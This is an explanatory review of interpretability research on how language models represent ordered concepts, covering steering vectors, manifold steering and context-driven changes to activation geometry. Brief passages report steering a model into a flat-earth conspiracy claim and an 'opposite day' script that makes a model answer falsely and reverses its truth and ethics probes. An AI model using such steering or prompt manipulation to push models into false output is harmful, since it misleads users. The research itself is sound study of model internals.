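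Modell and his co-authors also tested whether distance along a curve matches distance in the concept. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order along the curve but unevenly spaced. Distances matched well (a correlation of 0.99) when they placed each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the logarithm after even spacing failed, so the match needs testing on other models.

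### Whether a circle counts as linear

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a flat plane, and so is linear in the wider sense that Yao and colleagues allow. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in that they lie in a flat space with few dimensions, but they also call them non-linear because that space has more than one dimension.

The reply is reasonable for circles, but "linear" in the wider sense is a much weaker claim. Any twelve points fit in a flat space of at most eleven dimensions, so the claim that the months lie in a flat space is informative only if it specifies how few dimensions are enough. Even then, we can't tell from the plane alone that the months occupy only a ring within it, or which months are neighbours.

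The dimension of a representation can be measured in two ways. Haiku's representation of character count has one non-linear dimension, because a single number gives the position along its curve, but the curve spans about six linear dimensions. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) compared both measures across whole datasets. The non-linear measure tracked how the meanings of words combine, while the linear one tracked more superficial aspects of how words are put together. Reporting only one measure may therefore miss a change in the other.

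### What a plot of a few components can hide

Most pictures of these shapes come from principal component analysis, and a flat picture can make a shape look simpler than it is. Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions. Both form rings that look round from above but bend up and down in the third dimension. In Karkada and colleagues' formula with σ = 1 and many points, the circle accounts for about 59% of the variation, and the ripples make up the rest.

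The shape that appears in a plot also depends on which components are plotted. Engels and colleagues showed the components in which the circle was clearest, usually the second and third. The first component corresponded to how strongly the feature was active, which changes the size of the circle, so they suggest that the whole shape is more like a cone.

A concept can appear as a ring in a plot without being cyclic. Engels and colleagues described the years of the twentieth century as circular, but 1999 does not lead back to 1900. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts an open loop for such a sequence, and the ends of that loop can look close together in two dimensions. A researcher can check whether the loop is open by comparing the distance between its ends, measured in all dimensions, with the distance between neighbouring years.

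## Changing activations to test which geometry a model uses

A plot can show that a model's representations of months lie on a ring, but not whether the model uses the ring. Researchers test this by changing activations while the model runs. If the model computes with a geometry, moving an activation along it should change the model's behaviour as the geometry predicts. For example, moving an activation around the ring of weekdays from Monday to Thursday should make the model answer Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday.

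### Adding a vector and measuring the effect

Most interventions assume the simplest geometry, a straight line. To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector to its activations:

$$h'=h+a\,v$$

Here h is the original activation, v is the vector for a concept, and a sets the strength of the change. The model then continues from the changed activation, h′. The formula uses the same v for every text, so it can work reliably only if the concept has roughly the same direction in all of them.

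*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measures the effect of steering with multiple-choice questions. One offers the model a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. The model gives each answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the impatient answer scores 1 and the patient one 2. The difference is −1, which gives the impatient answer 27% of their combined probability. If steering towards impatience changes the scores to 1.8 and 1.6, the difference becomes 0.2 and the impatient answer's share rises to 55%. The size of the effect is the change in the difference, 1.2. This measure detects shifts too small to change the model's choice, but it doesn't show whether steering has made the model's writing worse, as strong steering can.

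### Directions for 512 concepts

The broadest evidence for straight directions comes from a paper published in *Science* in February 2026. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that the researchers identified and influenced 512 concepts in open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. The concepts fell into five classes, including fears, moods and locations, and the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English.

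They found the directions with recursive feature machines. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the paper, explain the method. It starts with activations labelled by whether the concept is present, and fits a predictor that guesses the label of a new activation mainly from the labels of similar ones. At each training activation it then computes the gradient g, the direction in which a small change would raise the prediction fastest. It turns every gradient into a grid of products and averages the grids:

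$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,g_i^\top$$

The next round uses M to measure similarity, which gives more weight to differences along the directions that mattered. After a few rounds, the steering vector is the direction in which M is largest (its top eigenvector).

This procedure can find directions that averaging the gradients would miss. Suppose a concept is present only when the first coordinate has an intermediate value. The gradient is (1, 0) below the middle and (−1, 0) above it, so the average is zero. But both gradients produce the same grid, so M still identifies the first coordinate. Steering is harder, because adding (1, 0) would strengthen the concept in some activations and weaken it in others. The predictor can be non-linear, but the intervention still moves activations in a straight line. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature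 learning* (2026) lists four other methods, including difference of means and logistic regression, that also move activations in a straight line.

The non-linear predictor was often only slightly better than a linear probe at detecting concepts. On one test of whether a text contained made-up claims, Beaglehole and colleagues' method was 93.8% accurate with Llama 3.1 8B, and a version using only logistic regression, a linear probe, was 93.5% accurate. On another, the figures were 68% and 61%, each uncertain by about four points.

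Finding and applying a direction took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. Steering improved the translation of Python programs into C++. Strengthening a conspiracy-minded outlook made one model produce the claim that a satellite image of the Earth was part of a NASA plot to hide that the Earth is flat. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, told MIT News that models contain such concepts but "they're not all actively exposed", and that steering can activate them in ways prompting cannot. AxBench, by contrast, found that prompting was the most effective way to steer.

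The 512 concepts are good evidence that straight directions work for more than a few well-chosen examples. They are weaker evidence about geometry, because the method adds a vector at every layer and every token position. An intervention that strong could work even if the concept followed a curve in some of the layers. The number of concepts also doesn't show how often a vector fails on a particular text.

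### Vectors that push the wrong way

Braun's thesis examined such failures in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2, using 36 sets of questions that each tested one behaviour. To make a steering vector, Braun recorded activations on 250 questions, once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the answer that didn't, and averaged the differences. Braun then added the vector at layer 13 of 32 and tested it on 500 other questions.

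On average, the vectors moved answers in the intended direction, but they moved the scores the wrong way on about a third of the questions (3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour). For the six most steerable behaviours, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on how Braun worded the training prompts. An effect of that size multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 8 to 23. For the six least steerable behaviours, the vectors moved the scores the wrong way on about half the questions, no better than a push in a random direction.

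Two measurements of the training activations predicted these failures. The first is the cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector, which is their average. If two questions give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the steering vector is (1, 0), and each difference has a similarity of 0.98 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) give the same steering vector, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the vector describes them badly.

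The other predictor is how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction. Braun measured this by dividing the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within each kind. If the averages are at 1 and −1, a spread of 0.5 gives a score of 4 and almost no overlap, while a spread of 2 gives a score of 1 and a lot of overlap. Researchers can calculate both predictors before steering, and across the 36 behaviours, higher values of either went with larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

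Braun concludes that unreliable vectors are straight-line approximations to representations that are not straight. Poor prompts are a less likely cause, because wording the training prompts in seven different ways didn't solve the problem, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one wording tended to be hard with the others. But the model might have no single concept that covers all the questions in a difficult set, and the correlations can't distinguish this from a curved representation. Classifiers found directions that separated even the difficult behaviours almost completely, but this is weak evidence that the model represented them clearly, since each classifier had 4,096 weights and only 1,000 activations to separate.

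Adding a fixed vector can move a point the wrong way along a curve. On the weekday circle with Monday at (1, 0), the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.377, 0.782). Adding that step to Thursday, at (−0.901, 0.434), gives (−1.278, 1.216). This point is at an angle of 136 degrees, between Wednesday at 103 and Thursday at 154, so the vector for "one day later" has moved Thursday back towards Wednesday.

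### A car on a curved path

In May 2026, Goodfire demonstrated the problem with a simulated car in a valley. Its researchers trained a small network to predict the next image of the car from the current image and an action, such as accelerating to the left. The network's activations for different positions of the car formed a curved string, with neighbouring positions next to each other. When the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved an activation along it, the car moved smoothly up the hill in the images the network produced.

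The researchers also moved the activation between the same two points in a straight line. Partway along, the image broke up and the car was blurred or had no clear position, then it jumped to its destination. Goodfire describes the regions between parts of the string as "voids" that the network can't handle. Some straight paths also crossed the string at an unrelated position, and the car jumped there.

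The accompanying paper, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026), reports a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the string and distances among the network's predicted positions, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers calculated the predicted positions from the same activations. The images are better evidence, because the network generated them itself.

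### Steering Llama along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer and fitted a curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the average output probabilities for each answer. When the right answer is Friday, for example, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and some on Thursday and Saturday, so the outputs for the seven days also form a loop.

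The researchers then moved between every pair of answers in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step, they measured the distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the curve of normal outputs. A lower total distance means the steered model behaved more like the unsteered one.

| Answers | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation with output distances, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, curved path | Departure from normal outputs, straight path |
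|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight path departed 2.8 times as far from normal outputs as the curve did. The probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight path. Around the middle of the straight path, the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any single day.

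The simple weekday circle explains part of the jump. A quarter of the way from Monday to Thursday, the angle from Monday is 39 degrees along the arc, closer to Tuesday than to Monday, but only 12 degrees along the straight line. The line then passes close to the centre of the circle, so the angle changes from 12 to 143 degrees over the middle half of the line.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from a path of normal outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the paths they found matched the fitted curve fairly well (an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, against 0.23 to 0.42 for a straight line). The match for ages was weaker (0.47, against 0.24 for a straight line). In another test, the concept was a word's place on a five-by-five grid, which the model had learned from its prompt. Moving along one axis of a fitted surface changed the word's row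 but hardly affected its column.

These results are good evidence that the curve describes how Llama's late activations control its answers, but weaker evidence about how the model computes those answers. Layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, after the answer has appeared, so the experiment mostly changes an answer the model is about to output. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried to steer intermediate steps. The straight and curved paths also end at the same activation, so someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday can use either.

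The method requires the order of the answers in advance to fit a curve. Weekdays have an obvious order, but sycophancy and persuasion don't, and the researchers leave such concepts to future work. They suggest that curvature explains the usual problems with steering vectors, but they don't test this on behaviours like those in Braun's thesis. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes learning the shape without labels, by training a second network to reproduce distances among the activations or outputs.

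### How models respond to small errors

Much smaller pushes can also provide evidence about geometry. A network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress the interference between them without suppressing the features themselves. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this theory's prediction that a model should respond more strongly to a push along one feature's direction than to an equally large push along a mixture of two features' directions.

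They rotated activations in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B slightly towards a chosen direction and measured the change near the end of the model. Small rotations had almost no effect. Beyond a certain size, the effect grew quickly. The researchers compared the size needed for directions such as wealth and gender with the size needed for mixtures of them. If one unit is enough along either direction alone, they describe the smallest sufficient mixtures by

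$$|x|^p+|y|^p=1$$

where x and y are the amounts of the two directions. When p is 2, a mixture needs the same total length as a single direction. When p is larger, the mixture has to be longer, by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$ if the two amounts are equal.

For directions found by contrasting pairs of prompts, the average p was 2.42 and the median 2.30. Entries from a sparse autoencoder averaged 2.28. Random directions and the main directions of variation averaged about 2.03, so the model did not treat them as special. The result for contrasting prompts held in five other models, and p fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the original directions further.

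The difference is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% longer than a single direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imprecise directions make the difference look smaller than it is. In a small network with known features, p fell from between 3 and 3.4 to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. They also give another possible explanation for the resistance to small pushes, which is that the model returns activations to a curved region where they normally lie, without correcting any feature in particular. The measurements show that some directions are special to the model, but they don't show that error correction is the reason.

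### States the model never visits

An intervention shows what a model does from an altered state that it might never reach by itself. For example, the blurred car shows how the network handles an activation that no real image produces, which may have little to do with how it normally predicts motion. Following a fitted curve reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Wurgaft and colleagues had only seven averages for the weekdays, so most of that curve is a guess about what lies between them. A vector's effect can also change during a conversation, so a vector that works on single questions may stop working later.

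Steering can produce sensible text even when the direction isn't one of the model's own units. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave Gemma the opening "The other day I met someone who" and added directions for poverty and for female. The model continued with a story about a homeless woman. The researchers warn that such a result doesn't establish that either direction is a feature. A high p doesn't establish this either, since their preliminary search for high-p directions found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

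Braun's seven kinds of prompt produced vectors for the same behaviour with similarities as low as 0.07, so some were almost at right angles, yet on average they steered about equally well. Two invented vectors, (1, 3.6, 0) and (1, 0, 3.6), show how this can happen. Their similarity is also 0.07, but if later layers use only the first coordinate, both have exactly the same effect and most of each vector is irrelevant. To find the part that matters, a researcher would have to remove pieces of a vector and check which removals stop it from working.

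## Instructions and examples that rearrange concepts

The weekday circles and other shapes described so far came from training. A prompt can give the same words new relations, for example by announcing a calendar in which Wednesday comes right after Monday. The activations for the days should move to match the prompt if their arrangement is fluid, but if it is fixed, the model has to handle the new calendar some other way. Researchers test whether the arrangement changes by keeping the words the same and changing only the context.

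### Familiar words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. (This is Core Francisco Park, not the Park who proposed the causal inner product.) They took a random walk on the grid, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave the resulting list to Llama-3.1-8B without describing the grid in the prompt. To continue the list correctly, the model had to choose a neighbour of the last word.

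The researchers averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the top two principal components. As the list grew, the averages in layer 26 came to form a grid. In a second experiment, they arranged the words in a ring and listed random pairs of neighbours. In layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were nearly opposite each other, as they were on the ring.

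To measure the change, they added up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E=\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

The energy is the sum of the squared distances between linked items. If A is linked to B and B to C, placing them at 0, 1 and 2 on a line gives an energy of 1 + 1 = 2, while placing them at 0, 2 and 1 gives 4 + 1 = 5. In Llama, the energy fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly.

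In a preliminary test of whether the model uses this arrangement, the researchers moved the last word's activation to another word's position along the top two components and left the other components unchanged. On the ring, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. Moving the activation along three components raised the figure to 77%. The components in the plot therefore affect the predictions but don't fully determine them.

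When Park and colleagues put the seven weekdays on a ring in a scrambled order, however, the circle the model had learned in training stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that the pattern with the most variation is not always the most important for a task.

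### Whether copying is enough

A model might continue the walk without representing the grid. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy the word that came next. If "sand" followed "apple" earlier, they make "sand" more likely after "apple" again. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) report in *Belief or Circuitry?* that a March 2026 post by Andy Arditi identified such heads in Llama-3.1-8B and argued that these heads fully explain the results.

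Park and colleagues compared Llama with a simple copier that needs to encounter a word only once or twice. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, and the copier's accuracy did not match this pattern. But a copying mechanism that needs many examples before it has much effect could also improve slowly at first.

Copying information from neighbouring days could also produce this geometry. Suppose the seven days start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a prompt puts them in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. Suppose also that each day's activation becomes twice its own vector, plus the vectors of its two neighbours in the ordinary week and its two neighbours in the new order. In a principal component analysis of these activations, the ordinary week forms a ring in the first two components, which account for 79% of the variation,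 and the new order forms a ring in the next two, which account for 21%. Park and colleagues found this pattern with weekdays, but this calculation uses only information about immediate neighbours.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that Llama does more than copy. They mixed stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring of the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, they found both shapes in perpendicular parts of the activations, and they say copying would have produced a single blend. The weekday calculation weakens this argument, since adding up neighbours' vectors also gives two separate rings. Their version of the energy measure, in which lower values mean neighbours are closer together, did not clearly support them either. For the ring, it rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 with a long one, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

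Kowalyshyn and colleagues also took the activation at the last token of a grid walk and put it into a ring walk that ended on the same word. In late layers, this almost completely transferred the preference for grid neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred in the ring walk. However, a late-layer activation may already contain the next word computed from the grid walk, so this is weak evidence for a map of the whole grid. They also added the average difference between grid and ring activations to new ring walks. This moved the predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. This suggests that the model has a general signal for which graph the walk is on. They conclude that the model combines copying with a representation of the graph.

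*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) ruled out the simplest form of copying in a related test. The test used a grid of 16 hidden places with four words each. A walk moved through the grid and produced one of the four words at random at each place it visited. The researchers left out certain pairs of words from neighbouring places. Gemma-2-27B still favoured those pairs in testing, though less strongly than pairs that had occurred. A head that copies only exact pairs could not do this. But the four words at each place had similar meanings, such as four animals, so the model could have copied what followed a similar word.

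### A redefined week

David and Fomin (2026) stated the new order outright in *Context Is King*, a July preprint from the company Zenity. They told the model that the calendar had been redefined, listed the days in a scrambled order and said that the normal order did not apply. They then asked questions such as which day comes two steps after Monday. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, about three quarters of the way through the network, and averaged it over many questions about the same day.

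They scored the result with representational similarity analysis, comparing the model's activations with an ideal ring:

1. Subtract the average of all seven days from each day's activation, because a large shared component would otherwise make every pair look alike.
2. For each of the 21 pairs of days, calculate one minus the cosine similarity.
3. For the same pairs, count the steps between the days on the ideal ring, going the shorter way round.
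4. Rank the pairs by each measure and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means that the rankings agree, and 0 means that they are unrelated. In the order from the earlier calculation, Monday and Tuesday are three steps apart instead of one. If the activations formed a perfect ring in that order, they would score 1 for the new order and −0.5 for the ordinary week. The score for the ordinary week would vary with the scrambled order, but it would average zero over all possible orders. If the activations rearrange completely, that score should therefore be close to zero when averaged over many scrambled orders. David and Fomin averaged over ten scrambled orders.

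| Model | Stated order, days | Stated order, months | Learned order, days | Learned order, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | +0.81 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | +0.54 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | +0.59 | −0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | +0.71 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.44 | +0.19 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.46 | +0.24 | +0.38 |

Larger models generally matched the stated order better, but size was not the only factor. Qwen-9B kept the learned order for days but mostly switched to the stated order for months. Gemma-E2B, the smallest Gemma model, rearranged both days and months. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.08 for the stated order.

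To test whether the stated order appeared only because the questions were about it, David and Fomin also used prompts that just mentioned a day or told a short story. In Gemma-31B, the stated order still scored higher than the learned order, by 0.52 for the mentions and 0.46 for the stories. The gap was 0.90 with direct questions, so the questions strengthened the effect but were not its only cause.

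### A tree made of weekdays

A stated rule can also change the kind of shape the activations form. In another experiment, the prompt arranged the seven days as a family tree, with one day at the top, two below it and four below those. In Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, the ring disappeared and the activations grouped the days by level, with grouping scores of 0.67 and 0.68. Relabelling the points on a stored ring couldn't have produced this change alone.

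The shape only partly resembles a tree, however. In larger trees made of ordinary nouns, words on the same level were close together, but parents and their own children were the pairs farthest apart. Among words on the lowest level, those with a closer common ancestor had somewhat more similar activations. Part of this effect came from the prompt naming siblings together, since it shrank when the researchers listed them separately. David and Fomin do not claim that the activations reproduce the whole tree.

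### Where in the sentence the new order appears

The results above come from the end of the prompt. David and Fomin found that Gemma-31B's activations at the weekday token still had the learned order, even though the prompt had already redefined it. The stated order appeared only in later tokens. Whether the arrangement appears fixed or fluid therefore depends on which token researchers read.

A defender of stable codes can explain this by saying that "Monday" keeps its code, and the model uses later tokens to work out another property, Monday's place in the new list. On this account, the ring at the end of the prompt is an arrangement of places in the list, and the concept of Monday hasn't changed. The prompts numbered the days, which would make each day's place easy to look up.

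David and Fomin object that the first and last days are next to each other in the activations although they are farthest apart in the list. But the model was also told that the order wraps round. Without that statement, the gap between the first and last days in Gemma-31B was about twice the typical gap between neighbours, compared with 1.1 times with it. The model therefore represented more than the position numbers. Still, a day's place in the cycle could be a separate property that the model attaches to the day without changing the day's own representation.

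### What swapping one day for another shows

David and Fomin then patched activations. When a prompt asked what comes after Monday, they replaced the activation at "Monday" with the activation for another day, such as Friday, from the same context. In the invented order above, Sunday follows Friday, so a model that used the swapped activation and the stated order should answer Sunday. With the ordinary week in the prompt, it should answer Saturday.

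Gemma-31B gave the predicted answer every time, across 42 pairs of days and two scrambled orders. The answer that fitted the other order appeared at about the chance rate of one in seven. A random vector of the same size also produced the predicted answer only at the chance rate. Smaller models gave less consistent results. In Gemma-E2B, the swap produced the predicted answer 90% of the time under a stated order but never under the ordinary week, and it worked only in early layers.

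This is good evidence that the larger models read the day's identity from its token and then apply whichever order the prompt sets. It doesn't show that the models use the new ring, because the researchers replaced the whole activation at the weekday token, where the geometry still had the learned order, and the new ring appeared later in the sentence. Engels and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses a shape, since their edits moved only a point on the circle. David and Fomin acknowledge that they have not identified which directions carry the effect.

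The models' mistakes are a reason to doubt that they find the answer by moving around the ring. If they did, rotating by five steps should be about as easy as rotating by one. When Gemma-31B had to answer immediately, it was always right about the next day in a redefined week, but its accuracy fell for two or more steps and averaged 57% overall. When it wrote out each step, it got every question right.

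The swaps also can't show whether the code for Friday changes between contexts, because each replacement came from the same context as the question. A better test would be to take Friday's activation from a prompt with the ordinary week and put it into one with a redefined week. If the answer still followed the new order, the same code for Friday would work in both contexts.

David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds the new geometry from scratch or reshapes a stored one. Both explanations fit for weekdays, but ordinary nouns such as "river" and "chair" have no stored order to reshape, so the model must build the ring from the prompt.

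### How ordinary phrases move a word

Most contexts do not contradict what a word means. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, by Zhimin Hu, Niu and Varma, examined milder changes as part of a study of 23 models. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral phrase, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five phrases that drew attention to something specific, such as the word's category or its sensory properties. The shift for a word w is the difference between its two activations:

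$$\phi(w)=h(w,\text{specific phrase})-h(w,\text{neutral phrase})$$

The shifts varied in size and direction from word to word. In the four models examined most closely, the first principal component accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation among the shifts, so the researchers concluded that no single direction dominates.

That figure leaves out any movement that all the words share, because principal component analysis subtracts the average shift before it looks for directions. The study's other measure implies that a typical shift was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, while random directions would be about 90 degrees from it. At 38 degrees, 62% of a shift's squared length lies along the average direction, and at 50 degrees, 41% does. The phrases therefore moved most words in a broadly similar direction, but with large differences between words. This helps explain why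 adding one steering vector can work on average and still fail in many individual cases.

Shifts for concrete words, such as "carpet", tended to be closer to the average direction than shifts for abstract words, such as "belief". The correlations were between −0.21 and −0.41, so concreteness explains at most about a sixth of the variation in the rankings. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less.

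### Whether different models share a geometry

Hu, Niu and Varma also tested whether one model's shifts could predict another's. Suppose that in Qwen2.5-7B the shift for "apple" is most similar to those for "pear" and "plum". The prediction for "apple" in Llama is then mainly a weighted average of Llama's own shifts for "pear" and "plum". Only the weights in this average come from Qwen, so the two models don't need to use the same coordinates. These predictions for Llama, Mistral and Gemma models were consistently better than those made with shuffled weights or random vectors.

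This is evidence that the models have similar patterns of shifts, but those comparisons were easy to beat. Words with similar meanings may move in similar ways in every model. If so, weights based on ordinary word similarity, without any information about Qwen's shifts, might work just as well.

The result bears on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. Hu, Niu and Varma describe it as the claim that models approach a shared ideal representation as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić re-examined the hypothesis in 2026 from what they call an Aristotelian view. One difficulty is that similarity scores can be misleadingly high. In thousands of dimensions, random vectors for 40 words are all nearly perpendicular to one another. Any two random models therefore have almost the same table of similarities, with ones on the diagonal and values near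 zero elsewhere, and would look nearly identical in a naive comparison.

Hu, Niu and Varma compared the other models' shifts with those of Qwen2.5-32B. They left out the diagonal and, following Gröger, Wen and Brbić, counted only similarity beyond what they found after shuffling the words. Similarity rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (a correlation of 0.78), and was less closely related to its size (0.31, not statistically significant). But five of the compared models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and better models may have more similar training data, so the correlation doesn't show that capability itself makes models converge.

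Models that shift in similar ways under mild phrases may still respond differently to a conflicting instruction. When David and Fomin redefined the order of the days of the week, Gemma-12B switched to the stated order, while Qwen-9B kept the learned one.

### Tasks that change the geometry in different ways

Hosseini and colleagues studied the path that activations follow from token to token. They measured the angle between one step and the next:

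$$c_k=\arccos\frac{v_k\cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert},\qquad v_k=h_{k+1}-h_k$$

Here h<sub>k</sub> is the activation at token k. An angle of 0 degrees means the path continues straight, and 90 degrees means it makes a right-angled turn. If the path is straight, the next activation might be easier to predict by extending the line.

In Gemma-2-27B's middle layers, paths became much straighter for natural text than for the same tokens in random order. During walks on a six-by-six grid, paths also became straighter as the context grew, and the model became better at choosing valid neighbours. The correlation between straightness and the scores of valid neighbours was 0.99, but it came from only five context lengths, and almost any two quantities that rise steadily with context would correlate strongly.

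The pattern changed when the prompt consisted of separate questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals. As the number of examples increased, the paths became straighter for the repeated formatting before each answer, but not for the answers themselves. With riddles, the paths for the answers became less straight. Hosseini and colleagues propose that models have several mechanisms and use the one that suits the task.

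That is plausible, but the absence of straightening does not identify the other mechanisms, and short answers provide few angles to measure. The study tested one model and did not change its activations, so it doesn't show that straight paths cause better predictions. The straightness of a path can also change without the arrangement of concepts changing, and vice versa. The study does show that a geometric change found in one kind of task may not occur in another, even within the same model.

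### Why the studies disagree

David and Fomin suggest that Park and colleagues found a stronger learned order because they taught the new order through examples instead of stating it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They gave Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models a walk on a hidden grid of words, followed by examples of a rule such as "move two places down". The models' activations during the walk reflected the grid, but the best accuracy on the rule was only about 40%. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%.

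The activations for the same words also showed the grid less clearly when the words appeared in the examples of the rule. This suggests that an arrangement learned from examples may not carry over to a later part of the prompt. Stronger reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better on words arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt gave the coordinates, so their difficulty was in inferring or using the layout, not in learning the rule.

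Stating an order doesn't always rearrange a model's concepts more than giving examples does. Llama-3.1-8B formed a new weekday ring from examples in Park and colleagues' experiment, but the instruction-tuned version scored near zero when David and Fomin stated the order.

The two experiments also used different measures, which could explain much of the disagreement. In the invented example that combined neighbours from two orders, the new ring was perfectly regular and had 21% of the variation. But David and Fomin's score would be +1 for the learned order and −0.5 for the new one, because the larger ring determines the ranking of the distances. Qwen-9B and Llama could therefore have new rings in their smaller components that the score does not detect. Conversely, if the new ring had 80% of the variation and the learned ring had 20%, the scores would be +1 for the new order and −0.5 for the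 learned one. A score near zero for the learned order in Gemma-31B therefore does not prove that the learned ring has gone.

To compare examples and instructions directly, researchers would teach the same model the same weekday order, once through examples and once through a stated rule. They would then measure both rings at the weekday token and at the end of the prompt, using principal components as well as the similarity score. If the learned ring stayed at the weekday token with both methods and the new ring appeared only later in the prompt, the two sets of results would be compatible. To find out which ring the model uses, researchers would have to move an activation around one ring while keeping its position on the other fixed, and check which order the answers follow.

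## How representations shift during conversations and long reasoning

Context builds up during every conversation, and also as a model writes out its work on a problem. Two studies from early 2026 tracked representations as this happens. One examined what happens to the difference between true and false answers as a conversation goes on, and the other tracked the meanings of made-up action names over thousands of words of reasoning.

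### A yes-or-no test of factuality

Lampinen, Li and colleagues worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They collected yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and had a language model rewrite each one to have the opposite answer, so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often.

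They showed Gemma each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the activation at the answer word. This let them measure how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They trained a logistic regression probe on general questions to give each answer a score φ, which is higher if the answer looks more factual. The margin adds up the gaps between correct and incorrect answers:

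$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\left[\phi(q_i,\text{correct})-\phi(q_i,\text{incorrect})\right]$$

Two invented questions show how the margin can turn negative.

| Question | Correct answer | Before: correct, incorrect | After: correct, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can chakras heal a broken leg? | No | 2, −1 | −1, 1.5 |
| Are chakras unable to heal a broken leg? | Yes | 1.5, −0.5 | −2, −0.5 |

The margin is 3 + 2 = 5 before the conversation and −2.5 − 1.5 = −4 after it. A margin near zero would mean that the probe no longer separated correct answers from incorrect ones. At −4 it still separates them, but it gives the incorrect answers higher scores. A probe that only gave every "No" one extra point would have a margin of zero, because the two questions would contribute 1 and −1.

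### Opposite day

The first test was a short script in which the user announces that it is opposite day and asks the model to answer accordingly. Two examples follow, in which the model says that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. By the end of the script, the margin for science questions outside the training set was negative. A probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed, as did both probes in Qwen3 14B.

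Gemma may not have changed how it represents the facts, though. Chat models learn to give true answers, so in short prompts the true answer is nearly always also the appropriate one, and a probe could be detecting either truth or appropriateness. On opposite day, the appropriate answer is the false one.

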